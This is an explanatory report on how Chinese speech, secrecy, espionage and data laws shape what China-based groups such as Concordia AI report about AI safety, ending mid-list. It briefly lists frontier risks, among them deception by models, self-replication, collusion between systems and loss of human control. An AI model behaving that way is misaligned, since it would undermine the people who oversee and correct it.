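# How Chinese law and politics shape what China-based organizations report about AI safety in China

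## The organizations, their reports and their readers

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system or lose control of it. China and the United States lead the development of the most capable models, so governments and researchers elsewhere want to know what Chinese laboratories and regulators do about such harm. Much of the evidence is in Chinese and scattered across policy documents, technical papers and speeches, so most foreign readers rely on organizations that collect, translate and interpret it in English. One of the main ones is Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing-based social enterprise, which is a business run for a social purpose.

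The party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) has power over any organization whose staff, registration or main operations are in mainland China. Working there gives the organization's authors access to people and meetings that outsiders seldom have. It also subjects them to Chinese rules on speech, state secrets, data and civil society.

A Western foreign ministry official who reads no Chinese might use Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) to brief her minister before talks with China on AI. The report says that Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. It also says that three Chinese developers had described their safety measures but appeared to have done little about the gravest risks. Its only mention of autonomous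 weapons is a line saying that it does not cover them.

A reader can check the count of papers against the database that Concordia AI publishes alongside the report. The finding about the developers is unwelcome to them, so a wish to flatter them is unlikely to explain it. The gap on weapons is harder to explain. The law may forbid the subject, the authors may have thought it unwise to discuss, or they may just have been writing about something else.

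### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and runs it. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he went from a deep-learning hardware start-up at Tsinghua University in Beijing to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, then advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He said he founded Concordia AI "around that time" but gave no year. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore, also lists an earlier job as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, Concordia AI now has offices in Beijing and Singapore, and he holds several advisory posts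 with Chinese bodies.

Kwan Yee Ng, a senior program manager, is the other person foreign readers are likely to come across. Her Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Kwan Yee Ng*, describes work with the United Nations, the global AI summits and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Ng, Tse and Jason Zhou wrote the 2024 report.

Concordia AI divided its work in 2024 into three parts. It advised on AI safety and governance within China, including as deputy chief expert on a committee of the country's AI Industry Alliance. It tried to build up the technical field with a fellowship for young researchers and a full-day forum at BAAI's 2023 conference. It also promoted international cooperation. When Tse described the same three parts on The Cognitive Revolution in late 2025, the domestic work had become more specific and included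 seats on national standard-setting committees, consultations for government bodies, and direct help to leading AI companies with their safety frameworks. Concordia is therefore trying to shape the field it writes about, and it works with some of the companies and officials it describes. In its 2024 report, it says that it receives consulting fees from companies in the region and has no government funding or affiliation.

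The first *State of AI Safety in China* appeared in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The second, published on 14 May 2024, has 107 slides on technical research, international and domestic governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion. A third followed in 2025. The fourth came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

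Concordia AI named 13 key research groups in 2023 and 11 in 2024. The number fell mostly because the 2024 edition applied a stricter test, requiring each group to have a senior researcher with at least three papers on frontier safety in the past year. Tse spoke in 2025 of around 31 groups that had "published a few papers". The higher figure may well reflect real growth, but the differences between the three counts are partly due to changes in the definition.

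*AI Safety in China* is Concordia AI's newsletter. By the spring of 2024 it had more than 700 subscribers at AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and news outlets. The writers aimed to publish every two weeks, published less often in early 2025, and were back to about two issues a month by the autumn of 2026. Much of the content is digest and translation, but the writers also comment on the official texts they cover. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that China's official white paper on arms control had raised the danger of AI combined with dual-use chemicals, and added that the white paper left out other weapons risks and cyber misuse.

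The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the newest of the regular outputs and the only one based on Concordia AI's own measurements. It began with a report for the third quarter of 2025 and tracked models from 15 developers worldwide. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, two American model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, were the only ones to stay above 80 points across one group of safeguard tests, which put them ahead of every Chinese family. Only four models passed 80 on a separate test of honesty. The report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but that safety against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, had not changed. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and in August announced that its risk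 indices had risen severalfold.

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia AI staff also contributed to a technical report that applied the framework to more than 20 models.

### Who reads the reports

Tse handed the 2023 edition to other participants at Bletchley Park. Concordia AI then briefed more than a dozen organizations on it, including the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of leading AI developers) and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. Politico and Sixth Tone covered the report. The list of organizations briefed is Concordia AI's own, and it doesn't show whether the briefings changed any decisions.

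Other sources confirm the reach, at least. Ng's talk *AI Policy in China* (2024) presented material from that year's report to a technical safety audience, and the host of Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* asked her what would most surprise "largely Western listeners". She was on the writing team of the first International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists her as a contributor. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* came out late because the organization took part in the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Concordia AI also runs its own forum at the Shanghai conference, where Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the international report, spoke in 2026. In September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quoted Tse as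 an expert, who said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks".

Some listeners rely heavily on this material. The host of The Cognitive Revolution told his audience that he had never been to China, but Tse's account convinced him that the burden of proof lies on anyone who cites Chinese recklessness as a reason to race. Tse makes a similar argument in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion piece for Time that attacks the belief that China does not care about AI safety. He may be right, and holding a view does not make anyone's data unreliable. Still, the official writing a brief should know that the head of her main source campaigns for one answer to the question she is asking.

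### The other publishers

Unlike most China-based publishers, Concordia AI is not part of the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a public institution under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It writes research reports and tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to Chinese companies to register for CAICT's assessments. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and studies their safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, calls it state-affiliated and one of the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research.

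The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it is a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad. They found its leaders' claims of government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. They saw few signs that CnAISDA itself tests models. Several members do, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the quality of their testing is "sometimes unclear".

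CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. The university also houses the Institute for AI International Governance under Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, and a security studies centre under Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents in China are generally party officials, and that research priorities therefore stay in line with national objectives. Academics also advise the leadership directly, so a paper from one of these institutes may be meant to persuade the leadership as much as to describe its views.

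Private consultancies sell or publish analysis of Chinese policy. Trivium China's head of technology policy research, for example, argued in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. A consultancy counts as China-based only if it is registered, has staff or has its main operations on the mainland, and readers have to check this for each firm.

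| Publisher | Ownership | Function | State body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Public institution under the industry ministry | Research reports, model assessments | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-affiliated laboratory | Models, safety research, benchmarks, policy papers | State-affiliated |
| CnAISDA | Network of universities, state-backed centres and ministry research groups | Representation abroad, advice to government | Claims state support; exact tie unclear |
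| Institutes at Tsinghua and other universities | Public universities under party leadership | Policy and technical research, expert dialogues | Public, though not government departments |
| Private consultancies | Private firms | Policy analysis | No |
| Concordia AI | Private social enterprise | Reports, newsletter, model monitoring, advice | No |

Publications from state-owned organizations can still be useful. Concordia AI reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This is one forecast among many, but it is better evidence of how people close to the Chinese government rank their worries than anything a private author could write.

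### What "AI safety" means in Chinese

The Chinese term is 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*), and its last word, *ānquán*, covers both "safety" and "security". The two English words now differ in meaning. Concordia AI uses "safety" for protection against harm that AI systems might cause through accidents or misuse, and "security" for protection of the systems themselves against attack. A Chinese official can mean either or both, or can mean "content security", the control of politically sensitive material, which English speakers do not expect the term to include.

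The third meaning matters a good deal in practice. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Singer and colleagues say focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. A committee of the AI Industry Alliance published what Concordia AI translates as an AI safety benchmark. Most of it concerned content and data security, with two further tests for whether a model appeals for rights or shows "anti-humanity tendencies". Counting such documents as evidence of concern about catastrophe will overstate that concern. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and warns that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

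Context often shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, without explaining what it meant. Sheehan noted that the clause came in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and that the leadership addressed AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that the clause referred to large-scale threats to public safety and not censorship, though it remained unclear which threats. When context doesn't settle the meaning, both he and Concordia AI write "safety/security".

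"Frontier AI risks" is narrower. Concordia AI took the phrase from the Bletchley summit and sorted AI systems by how general and how potentially harmful they are. Its reports cover severe risks from two kinds: highly capable general-purpose models, and specialised models with dangerous abilities, such as those for bioengineering. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fell outside as a low-risk narrow system, and GPT-3 as too weak. GPT-3.5 counted as frontier in 2024, which shows how fast the line moves. The technical report that grew out of the joint framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory gives a fuller idea of the risks themselves:

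- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation of people
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception by models
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

The list does not include censorship, surveillance or bias. A report on frontier risks can cover its stated subject without discussing any of them.

### Why something is missing

An omission can have three causes, and they call for different responses from the reader.

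Legal prohibition means that publishing would break a rule or an order. A likely example is Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer that kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its model GLM-5.3. The ledger later disappeared from its website, where the company now says that future findings will go out through state vulnerability databases. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, connects the change with Beijing's rules on disclosing such flaws. The connection is plausible, but it is his inference. Z.ai may have received an instruction, or it may have acted early to stay out of trouble.

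The second cause is caution, usually called self-censorship. An author omits or softens something for fear of the consequences, without being ordered to. This rarely leaves a document behind, so an outsider can suspect it from a pattern but generally needs the author's own word to know it happened.

Some omissions come from ordinary decisions about scope. For its 2024 database, Concordia AI counted only papers on large models and on AI for science because it wanted a clearly defined set, and it accepted that this would exclude many relevant papers on smaller models. Politics is an unlikely reason for that exclusion. Other omissions come from a lack of information. The same report describes the internal ethics practices of Chinese companies as largely a black box.

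Readers can easily mistake the absence of a duty to publish for a ban. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not require them to tell the public. Colville points out that American law has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either. A Chinese laboratory that does not disclose an accident may be obeying an order, avoiding official attention or protecting its reputation as a firm anywhere might, and these causes can overlap.

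The gap the official found on autonomous weapons is of this kind. Concordia AI gives a research reason for it, the report's focus on non-military risks. An institute in London could choose the same focus for the same reason, but authors in Beijing would also have legal reasons, and reasons of caution, to leave these weapons out. The official cannot tell from the report how much each reason mattered. She can tell her minister that the report does not cover autonomous weapons and that she needs another source on them, but not that fear explains the omission.

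## What speech, secrecy and espionage law puts at risk

Chinese law allows an author in Beijing to describe published rules, research papers and company policies on AI safety, name the developers that have done little, and send the result to foreign readers. She runs a legal risk when she attacks the political system or gives foreigners information that the state has not published. The second risk is harder to judge in advance, because officials may decide that a fact is secret only after she has published it.

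### Criticism

Article 35 of China's constitution gives citizens freedom of speech and of the press. Article 51 forbids them to use their freedoms against the interests of the state, society or the collective, and Articles 53 and 54 require them to keep state secrets and protect the country's security, honour and interests. Chinese courts do not strike down laws for breaching the constitution, so an author on trial can cite Article 35 but can't expect a judge to set aside an offence because of it.

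In practice, the Criminal Law sets the limits that matter. Article 105 makes it a crime to incite others to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system "using rumor mongering or defamation or other means", as translated in *Silencing Critics by Exploiting National Security and State Secrets Laws*, by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). The CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, says the authorities use this article and Article 111, on secrets, against dissent more often than other national security offences. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years for inciting subversion, relying partly on essays he had published on foreign websites. AI safety reports are very different from his calls for constitutional democracy, though a report that blamed a dangerous accident on one-party rule would be more similar.

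Article 293 punishes "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". It originally covered street disorder, but in 2013 China's highest court and its chief prosecuting body extended it to people who knowingly spread false information online and cause serious public disorder. An author who disputes the official account of an AI accident is more exposed to this charge than one who criticises a technical standard, because the police can call her account false. Zhang Zhan, who reported on the first Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan and posted on YouTube, Twitter and Chinese platforms, was sentenced to four years in prison for this offence in 2020. In lesser cases, the police can detain people for up to 15 days without a trial under a public security law, the latest revision of which took effect on 1 January 2026.

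Censors block some subjects regardless of whether discussing them would lead to prosecution. In Feinberg, Wang and Patja's *Yaqiu Wang on Surveillance, Censorship, and Emerging Technologies in the PRC* (2026), human rights advocate Yaqiu Wang said that Xi Jinping's private life and wealth are absolutely forbidden topics on the Chinese internet, and that real-name registration lets the government know who posted what. Reports on AI safety seldom need to discuss Xi's private life or wealth, so secrecy rules affect their authors more than these bans do.

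### State secrets and work secrets

The definition of a state secret has three parts. Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), the matter must have a vital bearing on national security and interests, officials must have identified it by legal procedure, and only a limited number of people may know it for a given period. Article 13 then lists the fields in which secrets arise:

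- major decisions on state affairs
- national defence and the armed forces
- diplomacy and foreign affairs
- economic and social development
- science and technology
- state security work and criminal investigations
- anything else that the national secrecy administration designates

Communist Party secrets that meet the same test also count as state secrets. Work on AI policy could involve nearly every item on the list. Article 5 requires all organizations and citizens to keep state secrets, so the duty applies to a private company such as Concordia AI as much as to a ministry.

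China's legislature passed this version of the State Secrets Law on 27 February 2024, and it took effect on 1 May. The revision kept the old definition of state secrets. Its ambiguity leaves the government discretion over whom to prosecute, according to *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), an alert from the American law firm WilmerHale. *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, still listed the 2024 revision as the latest on 12 March 2026.

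Only state organs and the bodies that handle secrets can classify information. Central and provincial authorities can use all three levels of secrecy, and city authorities can use the lower two. China's state secrets law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), forbids anyone to copy, record or store secrets illegally, send them over the internet without approved protection, or mention them in private correspondence (Article 29). Article 33 applies the secrecy rules to newspapers, books and anything people produce or publish online. Breaches that fall short of a crime lead to workplace discipline and the loss of any illegal income. Serious breaches go to the criminal courts. Article 398 of the Criminal Law covers both deliberate leaks and those caused by gross carelessness.

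*China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to secrets, but that companies dealing with them should also take care. Concordia AI falls at least into the second group, since its staff sit on national standards committees and advise government bodies.

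The revision also added "work secrets". Article 64 requires agencies to protect information that they produce or obtain in their duties and that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if released. The legislature left the details to separate rules. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) warns that the term has no clear definition, and Radio Free Asia (2024) presented it as a widening of the law. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, counters that the category applies to government circles, not to the general public or businesses, and traces the duty back to the Civil Servant Law of 2005.

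The text supports Geopolitechs's reading. Article 64 instructs agencies and sets no penalty for private authors. The classification rules in force since 1 May 2025, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), even forbid officials to classify a work secret as a state secret. For reports on AI safety, the new work-secret category therefore mainly affects authors' sources. A civil servant who passes on a draft standard or unpublished test results can lose her post, so the author may never see the document. An author who obtains it and sends it abroad still has to consider espionage law, whatever label the document carries.

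### Intelligence and espionage

Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence for an organization or person outside the country. Including "intelligence" makes the article much broader than the State Secrets Law, because information can count as intelligence without having been classified. Human Rights in China's *Outline of States Secrets Law System in the PRC* gives the definition of intelligence as matters concerning state security and interests that are not yet public or should not be.

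That definition comes from the Supreme People's Court's guidance to judges, *最高人民法院关于审理为境外窃取、刺探、收买、非法提供国家秘密、情报案件具体应用法律若干问题的解释* (2001). The guidance also applies Article 111 to people who send secrets or intelligence abroad over the internet. The usual sentence is five to ten years. Supplying foreigners with more than three secrets at the lowest level of secrecy can bring a sentence of up to ten years, according to Dui Hua, an American group that follows political cases in China. CBS News' *Leaking Chinese Secrets Now Deadly* (2001) reported that the guidance explicitly approved death sentences for the gravest cases. The court issued the guidance two weeks after an overseas publisher released what it claimed were secret party documents on the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

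A person can be punished for passing on a document even if it is not marked "secret". As the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *The Revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law*, courts could already punish anyone who supplied unmarked material and knew, or should have known, that it related to national security or interests.

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law on 26 April 2023, and the revision took effect on 1 July. Article 4(3) of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) extends espionage beyond secrets and intelligence to "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". The clause covers overseas organizations and individuals, anyone they instigate or fund, and anyone in China who colludes with them. The wording was the same in April 2026. Hogan Lovells noted in *China amends the Anti-Espionage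 Law* (2023) that the legislature had left key terms undefined.

The clause gives authors some protection because it treats supplying a document as espionage only if it is done "illegally", and no rule makes it illegal to give a foreigner a published standard. The protection is weaker for unpublished material, because a secrecy rule or confidentiality duty often makes supplying it illegal.

The State Council's 2017 rules for implementing the earlier version of the Counter-Espionage Law (*中华人民共和国反间谍法实施细则*) counted the Chinese branches of foreign organizations as overseas organizations. Under that definition, a researcher who writes a private memo for a foreign foundation's Beijing office is supplying it to an overseas organization.

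State security officers run the investigations and have broad powers before any judge is involved. With approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above, they can inspect a person's electronic devices and read and take files (Articles 25 and 26). They normally need only the approval of the head of the department handling the case to summon someone for questioning, which can last eight hours, or up to 24 in complex cases that may end in detention or a criminal charge (Article 27). The person has no right to refuse to give information (Article 32). Provincial authorities can stop a suspect from leaving the country, and the central ministry can stop any citizen it thinks may harm national security once abroad (Article 33). For espionage that does not amount to a crime, the officers themselves can impose up to 15 days' detention and a fine.

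If the case may be criminal, the national or provincial secrecy department decides under Article 38 whether the material was a secret or intelligence. The article does not require an outside department to rule on the "other" documents and data in Article 4, which are the broadest part of the definition.

The Ministry of State Security has itself read the law broadly. In a summary carried by Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), the website China Digital Times reviewed three years of the ministry's WeChat posts and found that its idea of intelligence gathering had spread to most areas of daily life, from dating apps to sea turtles. These posts are not law, but they come from the body that decides whom to investigate. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026) also promised strict punishment for crimes against national security, in a year when prosecutors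 approved 11.7 per cent fewer arrests overall.

#### The Capvision case

Capvision is an expert network, a consultancy that pays specialists to talk to clients, many of them investors researching an industry. In May 2023 state security officers raided its offices in several Chinese cities, and state television broadcast the operation. According to the broadcast, foreign clients had used the firm to obtain sensitive information from people in fields such as defence and advanced technology, and a senior researcher at a state-owned enterprise had been sentenced to six years in prison for supplying secrets and intelligence through such consultations. Almost all of this comes from the authorities, and outsiders have had no way to check it.

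The raids came after the legislature passed the revised Counter-Espionage Law but before it took effect, so the authorities already had the powers they needed. The case concerned conversations rather than publishing. The firm found people with inside knowledge, paid them, and passed what they knew to clients abroad. An AI safety author who interviews engineers at a Chinese laboratory for an English-language report does something similar, even if she pays nobody and asks only about safety tests, whereas an author who only summarises published papers does not.

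### When public information is not safe

An author who uses only public sources has some protection. Under Article 20 of the State Secrets Law, anything an agency formally publishes counts as declassified from the moment of publication. Article 29 of the 2025 classification rules forbids officials to classify anything that has already been lawfully published or whose spread they can no longer control. The law's implementing regulations, which took effect in September 2024, also bar agencies from classifying matters that the law requires them to disclose (State Council, 2024). These rules cover laws, official standards and leaders' published speeches, which make up much of what organizations like Concordia AI write about.

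But a document that people can read online may still not be lawfully public. Gao Yu, a Chinese journalist, went to prison for sending abroad Document No. 9, an internal party directive that warned against ideas such as press freedom and judicial independence. According to Dui Hua, the court noted in its judgment that the full text had been viewed online 26,197 times by April 2014. Anyone who quoted it after that could still have been at legal risk, because the party had never published it and the court's definition of intelligence includes matters that "should not" be public. Quoting a leaked draft of an AI regulation would raise the same problem.

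An author also cannot look up what is secret. Each field has detailed lists that set out which matters officials must classify and at what level, but Article 15 of the State Secrets Law requires publication of those lists only "within a relevant range". Under Article 8 of the classification rules, a list can itself be a state secret.

Officials can also decide whether material is secret after an author has used it. In a leak case, Article 53 of the State Secrets Law lets investigators ask the secrecy department whether the material was secret, which may happen months later. Article 49 of the classification rules lets a higher body step in when a lower one has classified a matter wrongly, and classify the matter directly. Suppose a city office gives a researcher the results of a model test, and its ministry later decides that they should have been secret. The ban on classifying published matters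 ought to protect her if the office had formally published the results, but she has no such protection if it had only handed them over at a meeting.

In 2010, a Chinese court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over an oil industry database and 15 geological reports that the authorities had classed as intelligence. His side argued that the database was not classified when he arranged to buy it. The case is old, and Xue was buying from people inside a strategic industry, but it shows that arguing that information was not secret at the time may fail as a defence.

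Combining harmless facts creates a different difficulty. Article 36 of the State Secrets Law tells the authorities to guard against leaks that come from gathering and linking data. The classification rules go further in Article 35: combined data that reaches a certain precision or scale can count as secret even when no list mentions it. Both provisions give duties to agencies, and neither makes it a crime for a private researcher to put public records together. She can't rule out, though, that a secrecy department would treat her finished dataset as something that the separate records were not. (Separate laws on data and surveys limit what she may collect in the first place.)

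The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's rules on investigating leaks (*泄密案件查处办法*), in force since 2018, define a leak broadly. A secret counts as leaked if it goes beyond the people allowed to see it and nobody can prove that outsiders did not learn it. Sending a secret over the internet without approved protection also counts. An author could therefore leak a secret by emailing a colleague a draft that contains it, even if she cuts the passage before publication.

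None of these cases involves a person who only summarised published AI policy. Gao Yu passed on an internal party document, Xue Feng bought industry data, and Capvision's experts answered questions for money. Ordinary desk research using open sources carries some legal uncertainty, but much less than work that relies on leaks, insiders or large datasets.

### Publishing online, in English or abroad

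Publishing in China can require a licence. Since June 2017, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, has required one from anyone who provides online news to the public. The CAC defines news to include reports and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, diplomacy and other public affairs. Only news organizations and companies they control can get a licence for original reporting, and the fine for operating without one is 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. Separate rules from 2016 require a licence to publish books and similar works online. A technical report on AI policy may fall under either set of rules, and its author can't be sure that the CAC will treat it as research rather than comment on public affairs.

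Content rules apply with or without a licence. CAC provisions in force since March 2020 forbid posting material that endangers national security, leaks state secrets or harms the nation's honour. Under Article 34 of the State Secrets Law, a platform that finds a suspected leak must stop its transmission, keep a record and report it, and must delete the material if the authorities ask. Because the platform must act on suspicion, a post can disappear before any official has decided whether it was secret.

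An English report on a foreign website mostly falls outside the licensing rules, which concern services to the public in China, and no Chinese platform can delete it. But its author is still subject to China's criminal law, which covers acts committed in China or with effects there, as well as acts by Chinese citizens abroad. The State Secrets Law has no exception for foreign languages. If the material is secret, a foreign audience can mean a heavier penalty, because a leak that might have brought a few years in prison under Article 398 can be treated as supplying secrets abroad under Article 111. Moving to an office in Hong Kong would help little. Winston & Strawn conclude that the security ordinance passed there in 2024 essentially extends the mainland's secrecy regime to the city.

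| Rule | Who must obey | Who decides | Heaviest penalty | If published in English or abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inciting subversion (Criminal Law, Art. 105) | Anyone | Courts | 15 years | Still applies; foreign collusion raises the sentence |
| Picking quarrels (Criminal Law, Art. 293) | Anyone | Police for short detention, otherwise courts | 5 years, or 10 for repeatedly organizing others | Still applies |
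| Leaking state secrets (State Secrets Law; Criminal Law, Art. 398) | All organizations and citizens | Secrecy departments on what is secret, courts on guilt | 7 years | Still applies, and Art. 111 may replace it |
| Supplying secrets or intelligence abroad (Criminal Law, Art. 111) | Anyone | Secrecy departments and courts | Death | The foreign recipient is part of the offence |
| Espionage short of a crime (Counter-Espionage Law, Art. 4) | Overseas bodies and those who work for or with them | State security organs | 15 days' detention and a fine | The overseas link is part of the offence |
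| News and publishing licences | Those who serve the public in China | CAC and publishing regulators | Fines and closure | Mostly does not apply |

### Six sentences from an imagined report

Suppose a Chinese citizen working in Beijing puts the following sentences in an English report on a foreign website. The grades are based on an analysis of the texts and cases above and are not legal advice.

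1. "The national standard published in May requires developers to test a model before they release it." This is plainly lawful. The agency gave up any secrecy when it published the standard, and the classification rules stop officials from restoring it. Translation adds no new information.

2. "Seven of the ten largest developers have published no plan for a model that escapes human control." This is plainly lawful too, if the author counted from the companies' public documents. The sentence is unwelcome to the firms but reveals nothing that they kept private. A firm might sue over a mistake, which would be a civil dispute and nothing to do with secrecy or subversion.

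3. "Party leaders punish independent criticism, and this makes a serious AI accident in China more likely." This is uncertain. Article 105 requires incitement, and the sentence doesn't call on anyone to do anything. But the article also mentions defamation, and in Liu's case judges used essays from foreign sites as evidence. One such line would make a thin case. A prosecutor could do more with a series of them by the same author.

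4. "Tender notices and job advertisements suggest that three state laboratories share a cluster of 20,000 advanced chips." This is uncertain. Every source is public, but no agency has published the conclusion, and the rules on combined data could cover it. Much depends on the laboratories. If one of them does defence work, the sentence becomes dangerous.

5. "An official who worked on the draft told us that the ministry will drop the test for loss of control." This is uncertain, and worse than the sentence about chips. If nobody authorised the official to talk, she has probably disclosed a work secret. The author has sent foreigners an unpublished government decision, which a court could call intelligence if it found a link to national security or interests. The subject is civilian, and the ministry may announce the change itself within weeks, both of which help her. If the ministry had approved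 the briefing, the sentence would be lawful.

6. "An engineer on the project told us that the army's new drones can choose and attack targets without a human order." This is dangerous. Defence is on the list of fields in Article 13, and the Central Military Commission alone decides which military matters are secret. The author got the information from an insider and gave it to foreign readers, and she could hardly claim not to have known that it concerned national security. She risks five to ten years in prison, or more. It would not help her that the claim is true, since accurate information is what the law protects.

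The sentence about drones would be lawful if the author had taken it from the army's newspaper or from a government white paper, such as the one on arms control that Concordia AI's newsletter covered. Secrecy law gives a Beijing author enough reason to leave out inside accounts of autonomous weapons, but she can still summarise what China has published about them. A legal ban therefore can't be the whole reason the foreign ministry official found nothing on the subject in the 2024 report.

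## What data, testing and survey rules allow researchers to gather and publish

Chinese rules on data, software flaws and surveys limit how researchers collect evidence and which parts of it they can send abroad, even when no state secrets are involved. Most of these rules don't apply to published material, so they matter more for original research, such as a new attack on a model or a poll funded by a foreign foundation.

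### Sending data abroad

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in force since 1 September 2021, defines data as any record of information, so a spreadsheet of laboratory accidents and a notebook of interviews both count. Article 21 requires the authorities to grade data by its value to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak or misuse would do. The top class is "core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's basic welfare or major public interests. Below it is "important data", which regional and sector authorities list in catalogues.

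The law doesn't define "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) summarises the cyberspace regulator's definition as information that may endanger national security, economic operation, social stability or public safety if it leaks. That definition could easily cover a power company's records of how its AI system failed.

Operators of critical infrastructure must pass a government security assessment before they send important data abroad. The law left the CAC and other ministries to write the rules for everyone else, according to *New era of Chinese complex data protection laws*, a summary by the law firm Fangda. In 2022, the CAC extended the assessment to all exporters of important data. A serious violation can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan.

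In March 2024 the CAC relaxed these rules. An organization no longer has to apply for an assessment unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data is important. It can also send abroad data from academic cooperation that contains no personal information or important data. In most cases it can also send ordinary personal details of fewer than 100,000 people a year. Concordia AI's database of published papers and the anonymous answers from a poll of 2,000 people should therefore cause little difficulty. An author who obtained the power company's records would have to find out whether the company's regulator had classed them as important.

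China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not give researchers a right to see a company's test results or require companies to publish them. The amendments raised many penalties and kept an older clause, more important to authors, that requires anyone who publishes information about system flaws or attacks to follow state rules.

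### The databases that closed to foreigners

In March 2023 China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database, told foreign universities and libraries that it would suspend access to some collections from 1 April, including dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data. CNKI cited the rules on data exports. The CAC had opened a security review of CNKI in June 2022, saying that the company held important data from fields such as defence and telecommunications. Around the same time, foreign users lost access to some company records at Wind, a financial data provider in Shanghai, and at Chinese business registry services.

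The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think tank research had prompted the restrictions. It cited work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers had used public procurement records to show that Chinese military units were buying AI chips designed by American companies. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so the link is plausible but unconfirmed. If the report is right, the authorities were reacting to what foreigners had inferred from public records.

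Because of the restrictions, readers outside China may be unable to check dissertations or shareholder records that an author in Beijing can look up. This affects technical safety research less than work on who owns a laboratory or what the army buys, because much technical research appears as preprints that anyone can download.

### Reporting and publishing software flaws

In July 2021, three Chinese ministries and regulators issued rules on vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) in "network products", meaning hardware and software. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules encourage independent researchers to report vulnerabilities to the authorities but don't require them to.

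Anyone who publishes a flaw has to meet several conditions:

- She must wait until the maker has a fix, or agree early publication with the maker and report it to the industry and public security ministries, which assess it first.
- She must publish the fix or other precautions at the same time.
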